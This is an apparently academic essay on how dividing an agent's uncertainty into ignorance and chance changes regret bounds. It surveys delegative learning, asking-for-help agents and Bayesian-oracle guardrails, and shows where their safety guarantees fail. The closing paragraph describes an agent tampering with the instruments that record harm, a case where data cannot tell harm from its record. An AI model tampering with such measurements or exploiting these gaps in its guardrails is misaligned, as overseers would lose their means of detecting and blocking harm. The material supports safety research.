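A division of uncertainty into ignorance and chance may make planning manageable but still draw the line in the wrong place, and regret depends on where that line is. Somebody who believes that the world is deterministic would reject C, the panel with the coin inside, because the laws of mechanics determine how a coin lands from how it was thrown. On that view, the agent's uncertainty is ignorance, and so is all other apparent chance.

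### Moving all the chance to the start

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proved a theorem that allows this view of many environments. For any partially observable Markov decision process and any finite number of turns m, there is a second process that no agent can distinguish from the first within m turns. In the second process, all transitions and observations are deterministic, and all the uncertainty is about the starting state.

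The construction amounts to filling in a table before the first turn. The table gives the starting state, the next state for every combination of state, action and turn, and the observation for every combination of state and turn. It therefore has an entry for every chance event that could occur, including those the agent never reaches. The probability of a table is the product of the probabilities of its entries. The new process draws one table at random at the start, keeps it as part of the hidden state, and after that only looks up entries in it.

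The recipe does not help with planning. It turns one of Armstrong's examples, which has five states and two actions and lasts a single turn, into a process with 488,281,250 states, although eight would be enough. But each table is an environment without chance, so every environment the recipe converts is also a mixture of deterministic ones. This suggests that the right division might be one that allows no chance within any hypothesis. For the panel, that seems to favour X and Y over C.

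But the panel can be divided into deterministic worlds in more than one way. Armstrong calls two processes equivalent if a single agent cannot tell them apart, and counterfactually equivalent if several agents who share the same table cannot tell them apart either. His example of the difference also applies to the panel. One coin could decide whether A leads to Heaven while a second, independent coin decides the same for B, or a single coin could send both buttons to Heaven or both to Hell. In each case, an agent that gets only one press has an even chance of Heaven whichever button it chooses, as with X and Y.

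| Deterministic hypotheses, equally likely | Expected utility if told which is true | Least regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is good; only B is good (X and Y) | 1 | ½ |
| Both good; only A; only B; neither | ¾ | ¼ |
| Both good; neither | ½ | 0 |

The mixture is the same in all three rows and no hypothesis contains any chance, yet the least regret ranges from ½ to 0. The rows differ only in what would have happened if the agent had pressed the other button, which a single agent never observes. Two agents at the same panel could press different buttons and compare results. Armstrong also proved that an agent can learn the same things about the starting state in every deterministic version that is counterfactually equivalent to a given process. So requiring determinism settles the division, but only once someone has specified how the results of the actions not taken correlate with the result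 of the action taken.

### Guessing a fair coin

The deterministic division has a stranger consequence in a longer game. In each round the agent guesses a fair coin toss, gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then sees how the coin landed. If we treat the game as a single stochastic environment, every policy earns ½ on average, so the value is ½ and regret is 0.

Over 20 rounds, the deterministic version consists of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of heads and tails. For an endless game, the hidden starting state has to contain an infinite sequence. *PEGASUS* (2013) uses a construction of this kind as an aid to searching for good policies, with an infinite list of random numbers in the starting state. Each infinite sequence is then a hypothesis of its own, and an agent that knew the sequence would be right every time. The least regret is therefore

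Rg(γ) = 1 − ½ = ½

at every γ. A longer horizon doesn't help, because past tosses carry no information about the next one.

A class can be unlearnable even when nothing is irreversible, as in this game. A wrong guess loses 1 − γ and has no effect on later rounds, so no hypothesis contains a trap in Kosoy's sense. But the class of all sequences is unlearnable, because every policy has an average regret of ½ at every horizon.

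The two regrets of ½ also arise differently. On the panel, ½ is the average of a regret of 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other. With the coin, the agent's regret is close to ½ in nearly every sequence, and the standard deviation of its utility is about 0.035 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.0035 at γ = 0.9999. The panel agent risks everything on a single press. The coin agent is almost certain to get a mediocre result, which nobody could improve on without foreseeing the tosses. Few people would say that the coin agent is ignorant in a way that matters, and this intuition supports merging the sequences into one stochastic environment.

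### Countably many sequences

The coin is unlearnable only because there are uncountably many sequences. Suppose instead that the hypotheses form a list, such as all the sequences that a computer program can print, and that each has a positive prior weight. In every round, let the agent consider the sequences that still fit the results so far and guess whichever side has more weight. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The true sequence, with prior weight w, always remains, so the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes and has regret of at most

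(1−γ) log₂(1/w)

in that sequence. For a sequence with a weight of one in a million, this means fewer than 20 mistakes. The bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the class is learnable.

No mixture of this kind exactly reproduces a fair coin, because it gives some infinite sequences positive probability, while every infinite sequence of fair tosses has probability zero. Armstrong remarks that his construction has countably many states in the limit of endless play. But for the same reason, an exact deterministic version of endless fair tosses needs uncountably many starting states.

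A countable mixture can still imitate a fair coin for as long as one likes. Let each hypothesis consist of n hard-coded bits followed by heads forever, with all 2ⁿ strings of bits equally likely. However it guesses, the agent makes n/2 mistakes on average before the bits run out, and its least regret is

½(1 − γⁿ)

For n = 1,000, this is 0.32 at a horizon of 1,000 steps and 0.0005 at a million. For any fixed n it approaches zero as the horizon grows, but at every horizon it is nearly ½ for some n.

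A prior that favours short programs includes these families for every n. Each family's weight depends mainly on the length of the program that handles the bits, not on the number of bits. The program also has to specify n, but some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a million, have very short descriptions. The family with that many hard-coded bits therefore still has a noticeable weight, and an agent with any realistic horizon will see only random tosses from it. Since far larger numbers also have short descriptions, the least regret of such a prior goes to zero more slowly than any computable rate. As with the password lock, the class is learnable, but no useful bound follows.

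### What repetition can settle

Merging all the sequences leaves nothing to learn, and separating them all sets an impossible standard. Most statisticians would, without much thought, choose a coin with an unknown bias, which lies between these extremes. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti gives a reason for this choice.

An endless sequence of results is **exchangeable** if its probabilities stay the same when one reorders any finite number of results. De Finetti proved that every exchangeable sequence of heads and tails is a mixture of independent tosses. For n results that include k heads,

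P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dν(θ)

where θ is the chance of heads and ν is a distribution over its possible values. Moreover, only one ν fits. If an agent thinks that the order of the tosses carries no information, its predictions by themselves single out a division into independent, identically distributed processes. The bias is what the agent does not know, and the tosses are chance once the bias is fixed. *It's all in your head* (2026) treats all probabilities as degrees of belief, even those about random events, and describes de Finetti's theorem as the formal connection between such beliefs and chances.

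Suppose the agent plays the guessing game with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If it knew the bias, it would be right ¾ of the time on average. Since it doesn't, it guesses whichever side has come up more often. Its chance of being right is ½ in the first round, ⅔ in the second and third, and 0.7 in the fourth and fifth, and it approaches ¾. Its regret is about 0.011 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0017 at γ = 0.999. Under the division into complete sequences, the agent's least regret would tend to ¼ as γ approaches 1. So under de Finetti's division, the agent's ignorance is exactly what it can learn here, and nobody had to choose the division for that purpose.

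This is probably the best case for a privileged division, but it covers few environments, because an agent's surroundings usually respond to its actions and the order of events matters. In 1980 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman extended the theorem to mixtures of Markov chains, where the next state depends on the current one. Their version requires the process to keep returning to its starting state, which a trap prevents.

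The panel involves only one toss, so the formula doesn't pick out a unique set of hypotheses. It fixes only the average of θ, the chance that A is the good button. X and Y (θ = 1 and θ = 0), C (θ = ½), and a pair of hypotheses with θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1 all give the same average. More can be determined if the panel is the first in an endless exchangeable series. If the agent is sure that the first two panels have the same wiring, only X and Y fit. If it thinks they match with probability ½, only C fits.

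Whether uncertainty about the wiring comes from ignorance or chance then depends on other panels. An agent may well have opinions about those panels, but its predictions for a single panel don't contain them. Someone also has to decide which other panels belong in the series.

### Two ways to write the universal prior

Without repetition, one might use simplicity to choose between the divisions. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior is the usual model of an ideal preference for simple explanations, and AIXI uses a version of it. But the prior has two forms, which treat chance differently.

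In the first form, every hypothesis is deterministic. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* defines the prior as the probability that a universal computer prints a string beginning with x when fair coin flips supply its input:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p))

The sum runs over the shortest inputs p that make the output begin with x, and l(p) is the length of p. Once the input is fixed, so is the output, and all the uncertainty is about which input the machine received. The second form, due to Leonid Levin, is a weighted sum over stochastic environments:

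ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x)

Here the νᵢ are all the probability rules that a program can approximate from below. (Their probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a program can stop printing.)

Researchers had long known that Solomonoff's mixture of deterministic hypotheses and Levin's mixture of probabilistic ones differ by at most a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors. Every input that makes the universal computer print anything starts with a code word for some simpler machine, followed by that machine's own input. Summing over the inputs that share a code word gives that machine's probability rule, weighted according to the code word's length. Grouping the deterministic hypotheses by code word therefore turns Solomonoff's form into Levin's. Conversely, for any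 mixture of Levin's kind, Wood and colleagues construct a universal computer for which Solomonoff's formula gives the same probabilities.

The guessing game shows how the grouping affects regret. One of the simpler machines copies its input to its output, so random input gives a fair coin. If its code word has 10 bits, its weight is 1/1,024. In Solomonoff's form, where every infinite input is a separate hypothesis, this machine alone contributes a regret of ½ · 1/1,024, or about 0.0005, at every γ. In Levin's form, the fair coin is a single hypothesis and contributes no regret by itself. The agent's predictions converge to those of whichever environment on Levin's list is true, so its regret in the guessing game goes to zero, at least for sequences that never stop. The same universal prior is therefore learnable in Levin's form but not in Solomonoff's.

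Levin's form is not clearly the right one, because his list is not much of a division either. It includes the fair coin along with every computable sequence of heads and tails. It even includes ξ itself, since the mixture is one of the rules it mixes, as Wood and colleagues note. A version for agents that act would likewise contain X, Y and C as separate hypotheses. If X and Y have weights of 0.4 each and C has 0.2 (ignoring all other hypotheses), the least regret is 0.4. Moving half of C's weight to X and Y in equal parts leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the least regret to 0.45. Experience cannot correct C's weight either. After pressing A and reaching Heaven, the agent still gives C a probability of 0.2, and the other 0.8 is now all on X.

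### Sophisticated cores

Kosoy's 2019 proposal to group hypotheses by the program they share is an attempt to find the line between structure and noise inside each hypothesis. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Now split the description of x into a program Q and an input y, so that Q prints x when it receives y, and admit only splits that are almost as short as the shortest program:

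|Q| + |y| ≤ K(x) + c

where c is a constant. Among these splits, take the one with the shortest Q, which moves as much of the description as possible into the input. Researchers in algorithmic statistics call the length of this Q the **sophistication** of x. Kosoy calls Q itself the **sophisticated core** and defines regret with respect to the groups of hypotheses that have the same core.

For a sequence of 1,000 random bits followed by heads forever, Q is "copy the input, then print heads" and y is the string of bits. Nearly all the 2^1,000 sequences of this form have the same core, because fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. The exceptions, such as strictly alternating heads and tails, have their own cores. The agent is now compared with one that knows Q but not the bits and so also guesses them wrong half the time. This removes the regret from the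 hard-coded bits, however many there are. The proposal is attractive because it recovers something like chance from a prior containing only deterministic sequences, without the designer declaring in advance what is random.

Kosoy's proposal needs some repair, however, because the definition, taken literally, allows Q to be an interpreter that runs y as a program. An interpreter has a fixed length, so if c is large enough, it qualifies for every x, and all hypotheses have the same core. The usual definition of sophistication avoids this by requiring Q to halt on every input, which an interpreter does not do. The proposal also leaves open what regret bound one can prove after the regrouping.

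The two buttons are close to the worst case for this method, because X and Y differ by a single bit. The definition ignores differences of a few bits, so whether X and Y have the same core depends on c and the programming language. If they do, the group behaves like C and the regret is 0.

With more bits the answer is clearer, but not obviously better. If somebody lays a thousand mines at random, nearly all the possible maps have the same core, so the regret from not knowing the map disappears, though the mines are as deadly as before. This isn't absurd, because if a map hangs at the entrance, the benchmark agent reads it, and an agent that walks past it still has high regret. But cores only separate bits with structure from bits without, while a guarantee for an agent among traps also depends on which bits the agent can discover before it needs them. Cores treat the bit that decides which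 lever gives reward in Heaven the same as the bit that decides which button leads to Heaven.

### Ignorance relative to a source of information

If the line between ignorance and chance depends on a model or a purpose, there may be no right division to find. Machine-learning researchers have argued about this for several years, calling uncertainty **epistemic** if it comes from a lack of knowledge and **aleatoric** if it comes from chance. They often add that more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* finds that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other.

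Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, define epistemic uncertainty as the expected excess loss of a predictor over one that knows the true function. This is Bayesian regret for a single prediction. They point out that if the prior admits only deterministic labels, all uncertainty counts as epistemic and none as aleatoric. The same thing happened with the coin once each sequence became a hypothesis.

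*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives an example close to the panel's. Suppose that in one case a coin's chance of heads is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and in another it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For a single toss, the mixture is a fair coin in both cases, so the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats in both. All of it is epistemic in the first case, but only 0.19 nats are in the second. The mixture therefore determines the total uncertainty but not how much of it is epistemic.

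The same paper also shows how a poor model can produce apparent chance. In one experiment, two classes of data points have a curved boundary between them. A model that can draw only straight boundaries remains too uncertain however much data it gets, so its excess uncertainty looks like noise. A large enough neural network removes this excess. The paper concludes that it makes no sense to call uncertainty reducible without naming the resource that would reduce it, which may be data, computing power or a richer class of models. It reports that Sale and colleagues (2026) similarly defend the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as one that holds relative to a stated modelling setup.

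*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the example closest to the two buttons. A hidden fair bit determines every label in one region, while the labels in another region are coin flips independent of the bit. The learner trains only on data from the second region but must predict labels in the first. By the standard measure, its uncertainty about those labels is entirely epistemic, because someone who knew the bit would have none. More data from the second region would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single example from the first would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the ways the learner can acquire data.

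Describing a situation as "ignorance" or "chance" conflates whether a fact exists that would settle the matter with whether the agent can learn that fact in time. When the panel has a coin inside, the fact exists because the coin has already landed. But staring at the buttons for a minute is like collecting data from the wrong region. The agent would need to read a reliable sign or open the panel with a screwdriver to get data from the right one.

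In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) offer a way to put numbers on the second question. They think two terms are too few for everything researchers want to measure, so they start from a decision and define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from its best action. The reducible part is how much this loss is expected to fall after new data, gathered in a specified way. If loss is 1 minus utility, the uncertainty on the panel is 0.5, and none of it is reducible if the agent can observe nothing before the press. One reading of a gauge that is right 60% of the time reduces the expected loss to 0.4, and a reliable sign reduces it to 0, apart from the time spent reading. These figures follow from the agent's predictions about the gauge or the sign and about the buttons, so they are the same whether the prior is written as X and Y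 or as C.

That is an advantage over the other candidates, which give either no definite answer for the single panel or one that depends on arbitrary details. But the result no longer describes the prior alone. It also depends on what the agent could have observed, which someone has to specify. Giving the agent a screwdriver, for example, changes the problem.

Some chance may remain no matter where the agent gets its information. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a model, which more data or better assumptions can reduce, from irreducible randomness in outcomes. Suppose a radioactive atom inside the panel replaces the coin, and whether it decays in the second after the press determines which button was the good one. In standard quantum mechanics, nothing that exists before the press determines whether the atom will decay. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic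 theory with the same predictions, attributes the result to the exact starting positions of the particles, much as Armstrong's construction moves all the chance to the start, but it also implies that nobody can know those positions well enough to predict the decay. So before the press, which button is good is a fact the agent doesn't know under Bohmian mechanics, and not yet a fact under standard quantum mechanics. Under either theory, no sign or screwdriver could tell the agent in advance which button is good.

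## What a safety guarantee has to specify

An agent that presses a button goes to Hell half the time, whether the coin in the panel counts as chance or as ignorance. If C is its only hypothesis, it also has zero regret at every horizon. A guarantee of zero regret would therefore be true of this agent, but useless to anyone who wanted to stay out of Hell.

A guarantee of low regret means little unless it specifies its hypothesis class, because pressing A has zero regret on {X} and fails completely in Y. It also has to specify how the prior is divided, because the same press has a Bayesian regret of 0 with C and ½ with X and Y. It has to specify the benchmark policy, because pressing A has zero regret compared with a person who would have guessed A. And it has to specify the horizon, because a wrong press in the panel with a 1% exit is harmful over a short horizon and nearly harmless over a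 long one.

### Three facts about guarantees

A guarantee for a fine division carries over to every coarser one. Suppose a policy π has a regret of at most ε under each of several hypotheses μᵢ, and we merge them with weights wᵢ into one environment μ̄. Merging leaves the average expected utility of π unchanged and, because V is convex, cannot raise the average value. So

Reg(π, μ̄, γ) ≤ Σ wᵢ Reg(π, μᵢ, γ) ≤ ε

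This holds for any weights, so the guarantee also covers unlisted mixtures. An agent that reads the reliable sign and presses the button shown has regret 1 − γ in both versions of that panel. It therefore has regret of at most 1 − γ if a coin of any bias sets the wiring and the sign together.

The reverse fails, since pressing A has zero regret in C and a regret of 1 in Y. One can work out how much regret a merger may hide. Let r be the least regret within the group, which merging removes from the account. The average regret over the group is then Reg(π, μ̄, γ) + r, and a member with weight w inside the group has a regret of at most

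(Reg(π, μ̄, γ) + r) / w

For Y inside C, this is (0 + ½) / ½ = 1, which equals the loss from pressing A there. A certificate for merged hypotheses is much more useful if it also includes r.

A policy's expected utility and probability of catastrophe do not depend on the division, because the policy and the mixture environment ζ* together determine the probability of every history. For example, pressing A leads to Hell with probability ½ under every division of the even-odds prior. The division can still change which policy an agent follows, as it did for posterior sampling with the third button.

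This requires that the catastrophe appear in the agent's history. If Hell looked exactly like Heaven to the agent and only people outside the room suffered, the agent could not tell which button was harmful from its predictions about its own observations. Somebody would have to add the harm to each hypothesis, and two agents with identical predictions could then disagree about the risk.

The third fact connects the mixture to single hypotheses. Let p be the probability of catastrophe under ζ*, and pₕ its probability under a hypothesis h with prior weight w. Since p is the weighted average over all hypotheses, it is at least w·pₕ, so

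pₕ ≤ p / w

With p = 0.01 and w = ½, the probability of catastrophe under that hypothesis is at most 0.02. Take a machine that, as far as anyone can predict, has a 1% chance of exploding when the agent switches it on:

| Hypotheses about the machine | Weight of the worst one | Chance of explosion under it | Bound p / w |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: it explodes with probability 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
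| Two: it explodes with probability 0.5%; with probability 1.5% | ½ | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Two: it will certainly explode; it certainly won't | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same risk from the point of view of somebody about to switch the machine on. The last row also shows why a worst-case guarantee over very fine-grained hypotheses is often impossible, since the bad thing will happen under one of them.

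The bound weakens quickly as hypotheses become less likely. Under a prior that favours short programs, a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to write down has a weight of about one in a million. The bound guarantees a risk below 1% under that hypothesis only if p is below about one in a hundred million.

### When the true environment is not on the list

If the true environment is not part of ζ*, w is zero and the third fact implies nothing about it. Regret bounds on the class don't apply to it either. More data need not help. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two biased ones. Suppose these land heads with probability ¾ and ¼. Each toss multiplies the odds between them by 3 in one direction or the other, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 10,000 tosses,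 the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, which puts the odds at around 10³⁸ to 1. The agent is then almost certain of one false hypothesis, and it will eventually become just as certain of the other.

A weaker bound survives if some hypothesis is close to the truth. Suppose that after every history the hypothesis and the true environment differ by at most d in the probability of any set of next observations. Over m steps, the probability of any event then differs by at most md, so the true risk is at most

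p / w + md

With p / w = 0.02 and d = 0.0001, this is 0.03 over 100 steps and more than 1 over 10,000 steps. So an approximate model can support a guarantee for a short task but not for a long deployment.

### Regret measured by what the user knows

Kosoy proposed a **subjective regret bound** as a certificate of safety for priors with traps. It compares the AI with a different benchmark, the best policy given what the user knows. As the horizon grows, the AI's expected utility under the user's beliefs must approach the maximum.

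If the user knows that A is the good button, the benchmark on the panel is 1, and the AI has to find out what the user knows before it presses anything. One question is enough, and asking it lowers the AI's payoff by 1 − γ if it takes a step. If the user doesn't know either, the benchmark is ½, and the AI may press any button.

This puts the line between ignorance and chance where the user's knowledge ends, so the designer does not have to choose it. A user who thinks in terms of X and Y sets the same benchmark as one who thinks of a coin, because the benchmark depends only on the mixture of the user's beliefs. The drawback is that the AI does not have to be safer than the user's knowledge allows, so it meets the bound even if it goes to Hell with a user who was guessing.

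Most of the difficulty is in learning the user's beliefs. In Kosoy's scheme, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, the AI asks questions in a formal language and attaches an explanation in ordinary words, and the user can reject the explanation. Users leave questions unanswered, contradict themselves and change their minds. To handle changes of mind, she redefines regret as a sum of losses over time, each judged by the user's beliefs at that moment. To keep the user's limited computing power from limiting the AI's, she lets the beliefs refer to computations the user could never carry out.

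Kosoy also pointed out that the bound guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, in which case realizability fails. Such an AI might be able to do catastrophic damage without being able to understand that its user would object.

### Dangerousness

Her remedy was a second requirement that should hold even when the first one fails. It uses a baseline policy π₀, such as doing nothing or imitating a human, and some event S that the AI can observe. Let π† be the best policy by the user's beliefs. The **dangerousness** of a policy π with respect to S is

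E[U | π₀ until S, then π†] − E[U | π until S, then π†]

If this is zero or negative for every S, running the AI never leaves things worse than not running it.

The switch at S protects future opportunities. Suppose the panel has no time limit, the agent earns nothing until it presses a button, and a reliable sign lights up after 100 steps. The baseline is to wait. At γ = 0.999, waiting for the sign and then pressing the right button is worth γ¹⁰⁰, or 0.905. An AI that presses A immediately gets ½ on average, because the sign comes too late to help it. Its dangerousness is the difference, about 0.405. Without the switch, the baseline would wait forever and earn nothing, so the AI that presses immediately would look like an improvement.

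Both terms in this definition are expected utilities of fixed policies, and neither involves V, so the average dangerousness does not depend on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. The same is true of any comparison between two fixed policies. Ordinary regret depends on the division only because its benchmark is a different policy in each hypothesis.

However, Kosoy asks that the bound hold in every reality that satisfies the basic assumptions built into the prior, not just on average. These assumptions include that the baseline is fairly safe and that human beliefs don't change too fast. This stronger version does depend on what counts as a separate reality. Pressing A immediately has a dangerousness of −0.095 in X and 0.905 in Y, but 0.405 if a coin flip inside a single environment decides the wiring.

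Kosoy thought the requirement might be feasible because the AI can test its predictions of the user's answers without any prior over the user's beliefs. If it draws 300 questions at random from a fixed source and predicts every answer correctly, it can be 95% confident that its error rate on that source is below 1%. It could then take only actions that such tests support, and otherwise follow the baseline. But the test covers typical questions from the source, while an AI looking for high-value actions will tend to pick out unusual questions. Kosoy's own objection was that the AI can never be certain that the user wouldn't change an answer after hearing another argument.

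The choice of baseline also matters. On the original panel, doing nothing leads to Hell after a minute, so for any event later than that, no policy can do worse than the baseline.

### Delegating to an advisor

The requirements so far do not specify how an agent can learn about traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent one extra action, which hands the current step to an advisor. The advisor's choice affects the world as if the agent had made it, and the agent sees what the advisor did.

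The theorem requires an **ε-sane** advisor, one that in every state takes only actions that lose no long-term value and takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. Delegating forever is not enough, because an advisor who pulls the two levers in Heaven at random is sane but earns only half the reward.

Each hypothesis pairs a finite decision process with an advisor who is sane in it. The agent uses posterior sampling in short intervals and drops any hypothesis whose probability becomes too low. Before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action cannot be a trap in any of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it usually delegates to the advisor.

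With N hypotheses, and leaving out constants, logarithms and some other factors, regret under each hypothesis is at most of order

N^(3/2) · (1−γ)^(1/4)

The number of delegations grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4). For a fixed class, it is on the order of 10 at a horizon of 10,000 steps and 100 at a horizon of 100 million. With N = 100 hypotheses, N^(3/2) is 1,000, so the bound falls below 1 only at horizons beyond a trillion steps.

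Kosoy had already proved a version for infinite lists in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). A countable class of finite decision processes becomes learnable, even with traps, when every member comes with a sane advisor. In the panel example, the agent would consider "X, with an advisor who presses A" and "Y, with an advisor who presses B", and delegating once would take it to Heaven. The advisor serves as the reliable sign. This class is learnable because it leaves out "Y, with an advisor who presses A".

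The regret bound applies to merged hypotheses as it does to any other, but an advisor that is sane under a merged hypothesis may not be sane under the finer ones. Suppose the advisor doesn't know the wiring and picks a button at random. It is not sane in X, where B is a trap, but it is sane in C for any ε below ½, because neither button is a trap there. An agent with C among its hypotheses could therefore satisfy the theorem, achieve vanishing regret and still go to Hell half the time. The assumption that the advisor avoids traps is reassuring only if the hypotheses are fine enough to distinguish the good button from the bad one.

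A single mistake by the advisor can lead the agent to treat a dangerous action as safe. Suppose the advisor once takes an action with a 1% chance of Hell, and nothing happens. Under the true hypothesis, a sane advisor would never do this, so the agent discards that hypothesis. Every remaining hypothesis allows the advisor to take the action, so the agent now counts it as safe. If the agent repeats the action often enough, it will almost certainly end up in Hell. Kosoy called the assumption of a sane advisor unrealistic for humans. She added that it makes the theory unsuitable for studying how AI could help prevent catastrophes, because it presupposes an advisor who can already avoid them all.

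### Asking for help without a prior

More recent work drops the list of hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) presents an algorithm that avoids catastrophe with high probability and uses no Bayesian inference. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to earn reward. The paper starts from the same choice between Heaven and Hell and lets the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state.

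The agent has no model of the world and sees no rewards. It relies on **local generalization**, the assumption that what the mentor would do in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. States are points in an n-dimensional space, and the error from using the mentor's action for one state in another is at most proportional to the distance between the two. At each step, a standard learning algorithm suggests an action. If the mentor has taken that action in a recorded state close to the current one, the agent usually follows the suggestion. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do and copies the mentor's action.

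Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's expected reward minus the agent's, each along its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent pays for it at every later step. The proof first shows that the total extra risk of catastrophe, summed over all T steps, goes to zero as T grows. If that total is δ, the lost reward is at most about δT. Both the regret and the number of questions then grow no faster than about

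T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This is less than T, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient, but when n is large it is only slightly less than T. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million steps asks for help on about 3% of them if n = 1 and on 53% if n = 10.

This result uses no prior, so redividing one cannot affect it. It holds in every environment that satisfies the assumptions, including X and Y, and it compares the agent with the policy of always doing what the mentor would do. The weakness is now in the benchmark, because if the mentor is guessing, the agent copies the guess and has no regret in Hell. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can outperform its advisor and approach the best possible policy, but only if there are finitely many states and the list of hypotheses includes the truth.

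The assumption about distances is also demanding, because it requires the agent to recognise every unfamiliar state. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut and his colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin. The agents ran past it to the wall. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better at deciding when to ask for help than asking at random.

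Liaw and Plaut (2026) replaced the mentor with the option of abstaining, which always earns zero. Their agent abstains in every state beyond a certain distance from the familiar ones, and this distance increases with the horizon. Within that distance, the agent follows its trained policy unless it has enough evidence that the policy does badly there. They prove that its regret grows more slowly than time if rewards change smoothly from state to state and each state is drawn independently of the ones before. Because of this independence, the agent's actions don't affect its next state, so it can suffer a very large loss but cannot enter a trap.

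### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues keep the prior but drop regret as a criterion. They want a guardrail that blocks any proposed action whose probability of harm might be too high. They compare the agent's hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. An action is safe enough if even the most pessimistic member thinks it is.

If the guardrail blocked every action that any hypothesis predicts to be harmful, it would block nearly everything, so it ignores hypotheses that the evidence has made implausible. This is safe because the true hypothesis rarely loses much credibility. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability never falls below δw, however the data arrive. The guardrail therefore picks a number α below δw and keeps at least every hypothesis whose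 current probability is α or more. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is then never higher than the highest estimate among the hypotheses it keeps. For w = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, δw is 0.5%, so a hypothesis with a probability of 0.5% can block an action if its estimate of harm is high enough.

This bound's usefulness depends on how the possibilities are divided into hypotheses. Suppose the guardrail blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm, and the agent wants to switch on the machine that explodes 1% of the time. With a single hypothesis, or with the pair at 0.5% and 1.5%, the guardrail allows it. If the hypotheses are "it will explode" and "it won't", the first has a probability of 1%, which is enough to veto the action. Finer hypotheses also have less prior weight, so α has to be lower, and more of them can veto an action. If every hypothesis is deterministic,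 the guardrail blocks anything that could conceivably go wrong. The bound is still correct, but it no longer distinguishes a small risk from a large one.

The paper's experiments show the same tension. An agent chooses among ten slot machines whose payouts depend on an unknown string of ten bits, and a payout above some threshold causes an explosion. There are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent survived but earned little. With larger values, the agent earned more but caused more explosions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

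Bengio and colleagues also tried a simpler guardrail, which averages the probability of harm over all hypotheses. This average is the same under every division, by the second fact. The guardrail prevented all deaths when the threshold was low, but at higher thresholds the agent often died, partly because the threshold applied to each action separately. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities let many agents die at a threshold of 10%, since an agent that takes 25 actions at that risk dies 93% of the time. A bound on harm therefore has to specify a horizon, as a bound on regret does.

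A safety guarantee also needs a definition of harm that the agent cannot interfere with. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the instruments record it. As long as the instruments work, the two make identical predictions, so data cannot favour either. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both. It can then block attempts to tamper with the instruments, provided that the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm.
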